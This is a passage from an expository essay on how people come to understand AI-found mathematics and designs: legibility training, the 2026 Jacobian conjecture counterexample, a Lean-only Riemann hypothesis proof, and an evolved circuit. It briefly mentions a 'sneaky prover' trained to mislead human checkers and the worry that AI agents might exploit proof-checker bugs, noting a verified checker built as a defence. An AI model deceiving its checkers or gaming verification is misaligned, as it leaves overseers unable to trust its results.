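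The effect carried over to people, although the training had used only a small model as the reader. As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. The same procedure therefore also produces a model that is good at misleading people, and readers benefit only if they know which kind of prover they have.

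The helpful prover's accuracy rose during training, but it has to be compared with that of a prover rewarded only for correct answers to tell whether training for legibility lowered accuracy. Researchers call any shortfall a "legibility tax". The decoupled prover-verifier games mentioned earlier avoid this tax by leaving the solver unchanged.

A solver trained in this way could remain largely human-blind, because its reward comes from a weak verifier and no person has to approve its solutions. A verifier trained on human text would bring in some information about people, but a small formal checker would not. Whether people can read the output depends on the verifier's particular limits. For example, a simple program can check the pigeonhole refutations, but a reader gets no explanation from them. A verifier that could hold only a few facts at once, or accept only short arguments, would push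 the solver closer to what people can follow, though the solver would still have no information about which lemmas a number theorist finds familiar.

Designers can also build readability into a solver's architecture. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) added a module of human-understandable concepts to language models across a thousandfold range of computing power. The module changed how fast the models improved with computing power by only a small, fixed amount. That is encouraging, though even a small difference in the rate adds up as models grow. A module of familiar concepts also does little to help a reader when the solver's reason is unfamiliar.

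A solver can also make its moves easier to use without explaining them. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) studied forms of chess in which a strong program and a weaker partner play on the same side. In one form, a coin toss decides which of them makes each move, so a strong sacrifice is a bad choice if the partner may have to find the only good follow-up. Programs designed for such partners outperformed engines based on AlphaZero in these games, although they were weaker in ordinary chess.

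The partners in that study were other engines, so its results show only that a solver can adapt to a weaker machine. To adapt to people, a solver would need a model of what people can do, so it would no longer be human-blind. It may also have to play worse moves. A prover can choose the most readable of several proofs without a similar loss, because each one proves the theorem.

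## How the Jacobian counterexample was explained after it was found

In July 2026 a language model helped find a three-line formula that settled an 87-year-old question in mathematics. Strong players could already explain most of the chess positions that language models have commented on, but at first even specialists could not say why this formula worked. Mathematicians explained it in public over the following weeks. The formula is short enough that readers can follow the whole process, from checking that it works to understanding why.

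### The conjecture and the map

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. Its *Jacobian determinant* measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. For the one-variable map x → x², the determinant is the derivative, 2x. It is zero at x = 0, where the map folds the line so that 1 and −1 land on the same number. Near a point where the determinant is not zero, the map does not fold, so it sends nearby points to different outputs.

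The Jacobian conjecture states that if a polynomial map in real or complex variables has a constant, nonzero Jacobian determinant, another polynomial map undoes it, so no two points map to the same point. Ludwig Kraus stated the two-dimensional version in 1884 and Ott-Heinrich Keller the general one in 1939, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. Several well-known mathematicians announced proofs that turned out to contain subtle errors.

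On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample on X that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. It sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

Only the first-order terms, z, y and 2x, affect the determinant at the origin. The matrix of derivatives there has rows (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), so its determinant is −2. Expanding the determinant at a general point is long but routine, and everything except the −2 cancels.

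Three different points land on (−1/4, 0, 0). For (0, 0, −1/4) this is immediate, because every term with an x or a y vanishes. For (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so

F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
F₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), reverses the signs of x and y. That leaves F₁ unchanged and reverses the signs of F₂ and F₃, which are zero anyway. So the map has no inverse, and the conjecture is false in three dimensions.

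Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed all this in Isabelle, a proof checker comparable to Lean, in their 20 July entry *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They also checked that adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional conjecture remains open.

### A certificate with 1,329 coincidences

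Checking the arithmetic shows that the conjecture is false but doesn't explain why such a map exists. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that one could check the result, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story" (*Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, 2026).

Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, measures how much such a story has to account for. (Mathematicians call it "digestion" when they rework a correct but opaque result until people understand it.) The map has degree 7, so its determinant could have degree as high as 3 × 6 = 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all but the constant one must be zero. The map consists of three polynomials with at most 120 coefficients each, which gives only 360 numbers to adjust to meet 1,329 conditions.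 By this count, the map looks impossible to find by trying formulas at random.

### Three ways to factor a cubic

Tao's account on his blog, What's new, starts with the product of a linear form L = as + bt and a quadratic form Q = cs² + dst + et². This product is a cubic form with coefficients ac, ad + bc, ae + bd and be. A typical cubic is a product of three different linear factors, and any of them can serve as L while the other two multiply to give Q, so three different pairs have the same product.

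Doubling L and halving Q leaves the product unchanged, which also creates less interesting repetitions. To remove them, Tao requires the *resultant* of L and Q, a²e − abd + b²c, to equal 1. The resultant is zero exactly when L and Q share a root, and it doubles when L is doubled and Q is halved, so this requirement fixes the scale.

The same requirement makes multiplication one-to-one near every pair. Since the resultant is not zero, the root of L differs from both roots of Q. A slight change to the pair moves all three roots only slightly, so the new product still shows which root belongs to L. Two different pairs can have the same product only if their L factors have different roots, so those pairs are some distance apart.

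Five coefficients and one equation leave a four-dimensional set of pairs, and cubics also form a four-dimensional space. Tao gets down to three dimensions by keeping only the cubics in which the coefficient of s²t is 1. The pairs that remain satisfy

a²e − abd + b²c = 1 and ad + bc = 1.

For a counterexample, this set must be ordinary three-dimensional space in disguise, and nothing about the two equations suggests that it is. But if a is not zero, the second equation gives d and the first then gives e, so b and c are free and each value of a contributes a plane. If a is zero, the equations become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, which force b = c = 1 and leave d and e free. That is again a plane. It remains to join the planes smoothly at a = 0, and Tao does this by working out how fast b and c approach 1. With his third coordinate rescaled to match Alpöge's, the result is

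a = x
b = 1 + xy
c = 1 − (3xy + x²z)/2
d = (y + xz + 3xy² + x²yz)/2
e = (1 + xy)²z + y²(4 + 3xy).

Alpöge's three formulas, be, 2(ae + bd) and 2ac, are the remaining coefficients of the cubic, with the last two doubled. The puzzling factor 1 + xy is the coefficient b of the linear form.

The three points from the check now have a meaning. They all go to the cubic s²t − t³/4, which is t(s − t/2)(s + t/2), and each point is one way of factoring it:

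| Point | L | Q |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | t | s² − t²/4 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | s − t/2 | t(s + t/2) |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −(s + t/2) | −t(s − t/2) |

The 1,329 cancellations need no separate explanation either. Over the complex numbers, a polynomial map that is one-to-one near every point has a Jacobian determinant that is never zero, and a polynomial that is never zero must be constant. The determinant is −2 at the origin, so it is −2 everywhere.

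This explanation also lets a person predict what the map does elsewhere. The origin corresponds to the cubic s²t, which has a double root at s = 0. Choosing s for L would leave Q with the same root, so t is the only choice, and only one point should land on the origin. The other two points run off to infinity as the target approaches the origin. When the target is (−1/100, 0, 0), for example, they have x = 5 and x = −5. An ordinary three-to-one map would fold, but this one loses points at infinity, which a condition on the determinant does not rule out.

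### The last step

Up to symmetry, there are three kinds of slice, depending on whether a cubic attached to the slice has three different roots, a double root or a triple root. Tao's choice of slice matters because only the kind with a double root gives ordinary space. He verified this by the calculation above but wrote that he had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. In his public conversation with ChatGPT, he asked the model to keep looking for an explanation that avoided coordinates, evidently without getting one that satisfied him.

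Van Dobben de Bruyn (2026), in *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line*, supplied such a reason in August, after blog posts in July that came close. Part of his argument is a count, which is easiest to follow in a finite number system with q elements, where ordinary three-dimensional space has q³ points. The linear form L can have q + 1 different roots, counting infinity as one. For each root, the possible forms Q, ignoring scale, make up a projective plane of q² + q + 1 points. Two lines in that plane are forbidden. One consists of the forms that share L's root, and the other of the forms whose product with L has no s²t term. Two different lines cover 2q + 1 points and leave q² − q. If the lines coincide, they cover only q + 1 points and leave q². If they coincide for *r* of the roots, the total is

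(q + 1 − *r*)(q² − q) + *r*q² = q³ + (*r* − 1)q.

This equals q³ only if *r* = 1. For Tao's slice, the two lines coincide only when L is a multiple of t, which is the case a = 0. When the attached cubic has three different roots, the two lines never coincide, so its slice has too few points. When the cubic has a triple root, one choice of L rules out every Q.

A correct count does not prove that the set is ordinary space. Van Dobben de Bruyn therefore proves separately that one coincidence is enough when the removed pieces are of suitable types, and his proof covers a much larger family of spaces. This proof requires the geometry of algebraic surfaces, so a reader who can follow all of Tao's algebra may still have to take the geometric reason partly on trust.

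### Where the terms and the numbers come from

Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, started from the formula itself and asked why the map contains the terms it does. They give three conditions that together allow exactly the map's sixteen terms. The first is a symmetry. If x is multiplied by some number, y divided by it and z divided by its square, the three outputs scale in the same way. The second is that no term contains z more than once, and the third is that a term of highest degree in each component contains x³z. The third condition seems to have been taken from the known map, and the paper leaves the coefficients as an open problem.

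Their conditions nevertheless remove most of Tao's miracle. Because of the symmetry, the determinant can contain only products of xy and x²z, and x²z can appear at most squared because every component is at most linear in z. The components have degrees 7, 6 and 4, so the determinant has degree at most 14. Only 18 terms besides the constant fit these limits, which reduces the 1,329 conditions to 18, on sixteen coefficients. Somebody who had guessed the symmetry might well have solved a system this small by computer. Tao's account also traces the symmetry to what remains of the freedom to rescale s and t separately.

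Van den Essen (2026) calculates the coefficients in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. He had worked on the conjecture since 1985 and wanted to see how a person could have found the map without AI. A former student, Stefan Maubach, pointed out to him that F₃ cannot belong to an invertible map because it factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z). If the map were invertible, its inverse would turn F₃ back into a single variable, which does not factor. (Of the three colliding points, one makes the first factor zero and two make the second zero.) So anyone who starts with a component that factors and finds two more that make the determinant a nonzero constant has a counterexample.

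Van den Essen starts with x + x²y + x³z and makes the simplest choice at every step:

1. He looks for two more components in which z appears only to the first power. The determinant is then quadratic in z.
2. The z² part vanishes if z is multiplied by u³ in one component and by xu² in the other, for some polynomial u.
3. To make the z part vanish, he takes u = 1 + λxy, and adds y² times a quadratic in u to one component and y times another quadratic in u to the other.
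4. The remaining part has to be constant. This gives 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0, so λ = −2/3, and it also fixes the other coefficients.

The determinant is −1/9, and rescaling the variables and outputs gives Alpöge's map. Every step uses undergraduate algebra. But van den Essen chose his starting polynomial after looking at Alpöge's F₃. He had first thought of the simpler x + x²y, but assumed that extending it to a three-dimensional counterexample was "too much to hope for", although his finished map shows that it can be done. A specialist could apparently have done this calculation decades earlier, given a reason to think it would succeed. Knowing the answer helped van den Essen mainly by giving him that reason and showing him where to look.

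### Who explained it, and with what help

Andy Jiang gave the first geometric account in a comment on X on 20 July, 9 hours and 43 minutes after Alpöge's announcement, according to the posting times encoded in the posts' ID numbers. Van Dobben de Bruyn describes the account as "also found using AI", and the comment begins with the word "GPT", which suggests an OpenAI model. Tao links to a geometric explanation on X, presumably the same one.

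If the model was a GPT, the first explainer was a different system from the solver and probably had only the finished formula to work from. This supports the view that explaining an answer is easier than finding it, since no one had found the formula in 87 years and explaining it took less than half a day. It is weak evidence that a much less capable explainer would be enough, because this explainer may have been about as strong as Fable.

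It is unknown whether Fable had the geometric idea. Monash Lens reported in the week of the announcement that the prompts and the model's output had not been made public, and Alpöge did not answer Roytburg's request for comment. On the forum Hacker News, the commenter j2kun passed on a suggestion from a conversation with Claude that the starting point was "almost certainly" an older example by the Russian mathematician Vitushkin, which uses fractions of polynomials. This explanation is plausible, but no evidence from the solver supports it.

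SonOfLilit, who is not a mathematician, made a more careful attempt in *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*. He showed one copy of Fable the map and had it write hints for a second copy that had not seen it, then adjusted the hints until the second copy found a counterexample. The hints included working in three dimensions, looking for a map that is three-to-one rather than two-to-one, and combining two maps whose determinants cancel. This shows a route that Fable can follow with help, but not which route it took for Alpöge. How Fable found the counterexample is therefore still unknown, although there are several good explanations of why it is correct.

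### Using the idea again

A second geometric picture, due to David Speyer, led further than the first. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, develops it. Draw a certain cubic curve in the plane. From a typical point one can draw three tangents to it, just as one can draw two tangents to a parabola from a point outside it. Now consider the map that takes a point of contact *w* and a distance γ along the tangent there, and returns the point reached:

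(γ, *w*) → (4*w* − 3*w*² + 2γ, *w*² − *w*³ + γ*w*).

This map is three-to-one, and its determinant is 2γ, which is zero only on the curve. Adding a third variable, and multiplying and dividing by suitable powers of the variables, cancels the factor γ and produces Alpöge's map. The two descriptions agree because the tangents through (X, Y) correspond to the roots of the cubic *w*³ − 2*w*² + X*w* − 2Y.

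The tangent picture extends naturally to more complicated curves, which give maps that are four-to-one, five-to-one and so on. Gallagher had already published this infinite family on 20 July, using a construction that looks different. Gao then found counterexamples in four and five dimensions that cannot be obtained by adding idle coordinates to a three-dimensional one. He credits the main idea to himself, and discloses that Claude Fable 5 helped with the proofs and the writing and that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped with checking and some later results.

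*An Explicit Characteristic-2 Counterexample to the Separable Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) is a cleaner test of the factoring idea. It concerns number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0. Alpöge's map is not a counterexample there, because its determinant, −2, is zero, so somebody who had only the certificate would have had nothing to carry over. But one can still factor a cubic into L and Q and fix the resultant and one of the cubic's coefficients, and the paper uses this to obtain a new map that refutes a version of the conjecture for such systems.

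So within weeks the explanations reached the highest grade, a concept that readers can apply to new cases. In November, *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) put the idea in one sentence: the points of the domain are cubics with one unrepeated root marked, and the map removes the mark. This nearly passes a test that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, described to Roytburg, which is whether you can hold a result in your head well enough to regenerate it from the idea. It falls short because a reader would still have to remember which slice to take.

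Explaining the counterexample took the ability of a good professional mathematician. Van Dobben de Bruyn used no AI, though he built on Jiang's AI-assisted account. Van den Essen's derivation required a specialist's sense of what to try but very little advanced theory. Neither mathematician had to settle the conjecture, which the field had failed to do since 1939, so for this result the explainer did not have to be as capable as the solver.

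However, this case was favourable for explanation. The output fits in a social media post, and many capable people wanted to understand it. The ideas that explain it, roots of cubics and tangents to curves, were familiar long before the conjecture. Explainers had to recognise these ideas in an unfamiliar formula, but nobody had to learn new concepts.

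## The Riemann hypothesis proof that was released only as code

On 20 November 2026, four months after he posted the Jacobian counterexample on social media, Levent Alpöge released another result he had found with Claude, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He published it as 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines in all, with a four-page note and no paper.

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s where the sum has no finite value. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis states that all its other zeros have real part ½. The zeros determine how irregularly the primes occur, so much of number theory depends on where they lie. Alpöge's code also proves the generalized hypothesis, which makes the same claim about the Dirichlet L-functions, similar functions used to study particular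 kinds of primes, such as those that leave remainder 1 on division by 4.

### What the Lean community certified

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. The certification used four criteria that Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days before the release, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog:

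1. The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians mean by it. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code has to prove that statement and no other. A library could redefine a term so that the theorem became trivial. Volunteers therefore wrote a file that takes the statement straight from Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
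4. The proof has to be valid and not exploit a bug in the checker. Lean's own checking program accepted it, and so did several others that different people had written in different programming languages.

The fourth criterion had become more pressing during the year. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unasked, but he still wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem if set theory is consistent. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

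All four criteria can hold even when nobody knows any of the ideas in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by looking forward to work that would explain those ideas. A few days later, Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett (2026), *After the heroes*). Releasing no paper did avoid one problem, as Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper differs from its Lean code, but this proof had no paper that could differ from the code.

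A rival proof appeared on the same day. Alessandro Masullo had written the 940-page draft without AI, and Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted it a year earlier than planned. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Masullo's proof fails, but it was readable enough for people to find that step. Readers of Alpöge's proof knew that every step was correct, but they first had to work out what the steps were about.

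### Three results in order of digestion

On 20 November Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three new results by how "digested" they were. Alpöge had worked on all three, using AI heavily.

Tao's ranking began with a proof that the Euler equations, which describe a frictionless fluid, can break down in finite time. This proof has both a human-readable paper and a Lean version. Second was a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can also break down in finite time, without the outside force that OpenAI's September proof relies on. Tao called its paper technically readable but thought somebody still had to write the proof up properly. Its strategy was already clear because it follows a route that specialists had expected, in which a computer builds an approximate solution and a rigorous argument shows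 that an exact one lies close to it. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean and seemed to draw on a vast range of modern number theory.

By grade of explanation, the Navier–Stokes proof was already a restructured argument, at least in outline, while the Riemann proof was still a certificate. A familiar strategy evidently helps a great deal, because a specialist who recognises it can guess what most of the pages are for before reading them.

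Tao expected the proof to take some time to digest, but said people could at least ask a human author about it. Alpöge can answer fewer questions than an author normally could. He says that Claude far outpaced him near the end and that he has little mastery of some of the theory the proof uses. He published a timeline, compiled by Claude, of how the ideas arose. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates it from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge warned that his summary of the parts he did not know well might make no sense. He can explain why he and Claude started where they did, which is part of how the proof was found, but he cannot always say why the later steps work.

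### The argument in outline

Bartosz Naskręcki's atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), describes the proof as one hard estimate followed by two well-understood deductions. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of the prime p, and 0 otherwise. The basic quantity is

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y,

where the sum runs over the whole numbers n up to y, and γ is about 0.577. The sum adds up prime powers with certain weights, and the other terms remove most of its expected size. For y = 10, the sum is 9.11 and G is 1.86. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for y of 10 or more G(y) stays within about 0.046√y of 1.84, which is log 2π. At y = 10 this allows a gap of 0.15, and the actual gap is 0.02.

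Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to G. If the zero has real part β, the height of its wave grows like y to the power β, so a zero with real part 0.6 would eventually cause swings far larger than √y. The proof excludes such zeros in three steps:

1. It constructs ceilings. For any small ε, it finds combinations of sums like G that stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε) for every x between Y and Y^(3/2), and it does this for arbitrarily large Y.
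2. It shows that a zero to the right of the line would break through a ceiling. Suppose that a zero has real part 0.6. With ε = 0.005 the ceiling is x^0.545, and the zero's wave eventually rises above it. The combinations use positive weights, which prevents that wave from cancelling.
3. It uses a symmetry of the zeta function. A zero with real part 0.4 would imply another with real part 0.6, so excluding zeros on one side of the line excludes them on both.

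An upper bound alone is enough because a wave that goes down also comes back up. The actual argument uses a Mellin transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, to detect roughly this kind of wave.

The difficulty is in the first step, which is based on an argument by Sergei Stepanov for a simpler version of the hypothesis that concerns polynomials instead of whole numbers. Stepanov limited the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial of fairly low degree that has each solution as a root many times. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repeats, so if every root is repeated at least ten times, it has at most ten different ones. At a repeated root, derivatives of the polynomial are also zero. The argument is hard to adapt to whole numbers because they have no obvious derivatives.

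In Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, the replacement is a long chain of *theta lifts*. A theta lift is a standard construction that turns a function with one group of symmetries into a function with another. Each lift stands in for one more repetition of a root. For a sum over prime powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, so a sum up to a million would need about a thousand. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

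This outline gives a reader the structure of the proof and an analogy for its main idea, but doesn't explain why a chain of lifts produces a ceiling. Understanding that also requires Galois representations and bounds from Iwasawa theory, two large areas of modern number theory. A person who knew only the outline could not say what would go wrong if the chain were shorter.

### Guides and maps

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, went furthest towards an explanation in the first days. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to a guide he wrote with Claude, Codex and Gemini, which covers the case of the zeta function. The guide grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 a day later. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, and two estimates that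 it proves from published theorems for suitably chosen primes. It then reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in terms of classical number theory, but does not prove any of them outright.

The guide helps number theorists by giving them thirteen statements in familiar terms that they can keep in mind, question and assign to colleagues. It also works in full through the simplest case, which comes from the lemniscate, a curve shaped like a figure eight. But readers have to take the thirteen statements on trust or find them in the code, and Lean has checked only the code, not the guide's wording. The guide is also a working draft that grew by a hundred pages in a day, which is more new mathematics than one person is likely to have checked in that time.

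Naskręcki's atlas divides the proof into fourteen components and links 107 declarations to the corresponding lines of Lean. Unlike most explanations, it also includes Lean checks for two of the deductions. Each check takes the ceiling or a similar estimate as an explicit assumption and confirms that the Riemann hypothesis follows from it. A reader can therefore accept that "the ceilings imply the Riemann hypothesis" without relying on the atlas's prose. These checks test whether the explanation is faithful to what makes the theorem true, but they cover only the easier half of the argument. For the arithmetic behind the ceilings, the atlas depends mostly on reading the source code.

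Other maps show how little one can learn from the code without knowing the mathematics. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* is a treemap in which each file is a rectangle. A program predicts each file's area of mathematics from the names the file uses, and its prediction matches a language model's classification of the same file only about half the time. When they differ, either may be wrong. Only one of the 175,187 files contains comments, so there is little other evidence of what each file is about.

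Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, built another map with Claude's help to see how widely AI-found proofs range. *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* sorts the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof's steps were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between steps joined different fields. Both figures were the highest of the five, but random sorting mistakes would inflate them, and the treemap suggests that such mistakes are common. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio provides better evidence of the proof's breadth. According to Torres's summary, he told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. If so, an explainer must know an unusual amount, as must a reader who wants to follow every part.

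Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a shorter account, which McBurnett lists in a round-up from 30 November. The 73-page account lists exactly which steps it takes on trust. This disclosure matters more when a language model does the writing. Tao has called AI's record on exposition decidedly mixed, because models tend to explain trivial points at length and the interesting parts too briefly.

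Alpöge's own written version is an extreme case. He did not release it because he considered it unreadable. He wrote that its first theorem begins by observing that a number other than ½ is either more or less than ½. He gave its length as over 250,000 pages, and many reports repeated the figure. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted the figure was a joke and that he had made the text as long as he could. It puts the real length at 60,000 pages. Neither number is a good measure of how hard the proof is to explain, because a program that transcribes code can fill as many pages as its user likes.

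### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge predicted on the day of the release that others would massively simplify the proof, probably at once. Three days later, in the post that Landymore quotes, he added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end."

Volunteers first tried deleting code on which the final theorem does not depend. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a Chinese news report, describes a project called rh-trim that could remove only about 8% of the lines this way, and the trimmed version never compiled. The project also found that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the proof, which is still more than a million lines, and that the rest builds the tools it needs. Many of those tools belong to established theories that nobody had yet added to Mathlib. A number theorist who knows these theories can skip much of the code that develops them, so the total length exaggerates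 how much is new. A second group of volunteers, working in the Lean community's own repository, cut the code by about a fifth, according to Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a complete rewriting that he had made with colleagues and Claude. It proves the same five theorems and comes in two editions:

| Version | Lines of code | All lines |
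|---|---|---|
| Original | about 15 million | 17.4 million |
| After the volunteers' trimming | – | 13.7 million |
| Readable edition | about 300,000 | 477,000 |
| Compact edition | about 76,000 | 113,000 |

Published figures for the reduction vary because people compare different versions and use different measures of length. Dehaye calculates that the readable edition is 29 times shorter than the trimmed version, while McBurnett gets 58 times by comparing its lines of code with all the lines of the original. When both are measured the same way, the readable edition is 36 to 50 times shorter than the original, and the compact edition is 150 to 200 times shorter. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented server, and the new version takes an hour or two on a good desktop computer. Rubinstein ran the compact edition through six checkers, and all accepted it.

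Sernau declined to say much about the method, but Jay reports a short description. Sernau expanded the definitions to get one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications, and then organized the result into definitions again. In the original, two files could contain nearly the same argument without anybody noticing, because each used its own definitions. Expanding the definitions exposed the repetition, so one argument could replace both. Some parts needed entirely new arguments, such as one that removed everything connected with Vandiver's conjecture, a statement about number systems built from roots of unity.

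This goes well beyond the shortening tools described earlier and is closer to removing a proof's lemmas and looking for better ones. Sernau and Claude presumably unrolled only part of the proof at a time to keep the flat version manageable. Replacing one argument with another takes more than finding repetitions, and it could make a proof clearer as well as shorter.

Sernau's team, who were best placed to judge, did not think the shortest version of the proof was the clearest. They made a separate readable edition with about four times as much code as the compact one, extensive documentation, and a guide for readers.

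Even the readable edition is hard to read. Claude wrote all of its code and documentation, and when it was released, no mathematician had read it in full and no paper accompanied it. Reading it at a thousand lines of code a day would take most of a year. The shortening does seem to have helped the explainers, since Rubinstein's earlier guide was 265 pages long and his outline of the new proof is 45. An outline can leave out more than a guide, so not all of that difference comes from the proof.

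The Lean community adopted the readable edition, and by the morning of 27 November its volunteers had made more than 2,000 further changes. The edition still had about 480,000 lines, and the number of declarations the final theorem depends on had fallen by only 1.5%. Dehaye, who once worked on the zeta function, concludes that the effort is stuck and needs a bigger step. He proposes one based on the Giambelli identity, a formula from combinatorics, but concedes that it does not shorten the proof on its own.

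He also points out that a shorter proof may never supply the value of a positive number that the argument needs at one step. The code doesn't work out this value, since Lean requires only that such a number exists. A mathematician would want to know the value because it might show where the number comes from and how the step connects to older theory.

### Outsiders and the solver's own company

In the first ten days, people outside Anthropic produced maps, guides and partial reductions, but they could not shorten the proof by more than a fifth, even with the answer and access to public models. Sernau, who had a budget and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that built the solver, shortened it more than a hundredfold in five days. One could take this as support for the parity argument.

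The comparison is weak evidence because the two groups differed in too many ways. Weaker models may not explain the difference, since many of the outsiders also used Claude, although Anthropic may have used a stronger version. Tao describes the system behind the original proof as an internal model. Sernau could ask Alpöge questions in person and perhaps see records of how the proof was produced. He could also run many agents without worrying about the cost. Many outsiders also had different aims. Rubinstein wanted an account in the style of classical number theory, and the first volunteers mainly wanted to know whether the proof was correct. The original code had no licence, which gave careful people a reason not to publish rewritten versions of it.

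One outsider may have come close to doing as well. A commenter called jychang told Sernau that he had completed about 70% of his own short version, in 35,000 lines, when Anthropic published first. Jay reports that he had used a single agent running GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 ChatGPT subscription. At the same rate, his finished proof would have had about 50,000 lines, fewer than the compact edition. The last 30% may well have been the hardest, and nobody has checked the unfinished code. Still, if his description is accurate, one person using another company's public model had done most of the shortening that seemed to require the solver's owner.

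A proper test would give several models of different strength the original code, the same budget and the same amount of time, with no access to Alpöge. It would also measure something other than length. The compact edition is a better certificate than the original because more people can check it and its parts are easier to find, but nobody has tested whether its readers can explain the proof or use its ideas.

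There is already some evidence that the ideas are usable. McBurnett reports that within ten days of the release, Axiom, a company that builds AI systems for mathematics, had extended the method to the zeta functions of whole families of number fields. The extension assumes three published theorems that nobody has yet formalized for it. With the Jacobian counterexample, new cases were good evidence that people had understood the idea, because mathematicians could state it in a sentence. Here an AI system can extend the method to new cases by adapting the code, so the extension may show only that the method is general.

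Expectations differ widely about how hard it will be for people to understand the proof. Alpöge thinks any real difficulty in the subject is a sign that mathematicians are still using the wrong definitions, and he treats the proof as something to use in finding better ones. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. Cutting the code to less than a hundredth of its length took five days, but that is weak evidence against him, because a program could check every line of the shorter version, while no program can check whether a definition is the right one.

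## Machine-made designs and algorithms that people had to work out

People accept a circuit or a physics experiment because it works when they build or simulate it. Unlike the Riemann proof, such a design contains no argument, so anyone who wants to know why it works has to work out the argument themselves. This took months for some designs and almost no time for others. Much of the difference came from the form the machine's answer had to take.

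### A circuit that relied on unconnected cells

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used simulated evolution to design a circuit on a real chip, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can set. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using a ten-by-ten corner of the grid and no clock (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*). This is difficult because a signal crosses a cell in a few billionths of a second, while even the faster tone takes a tenth of a millisecond to repeat.

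The program began with fifty random settings of the cells. It tried each one on the chip, scored the output, and bred the next fifty from the better ones with a few random changes. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit gave a steady high voltage for one tone and a steady low voltage for the other.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson had a program hold one cell's output constant, retest the circuit, and keep that output constant if performance did not drop. Repeating this left only 32 cells whose outputs could still change. Some of them had no wired path to the circuit's output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them constant. Thompson suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

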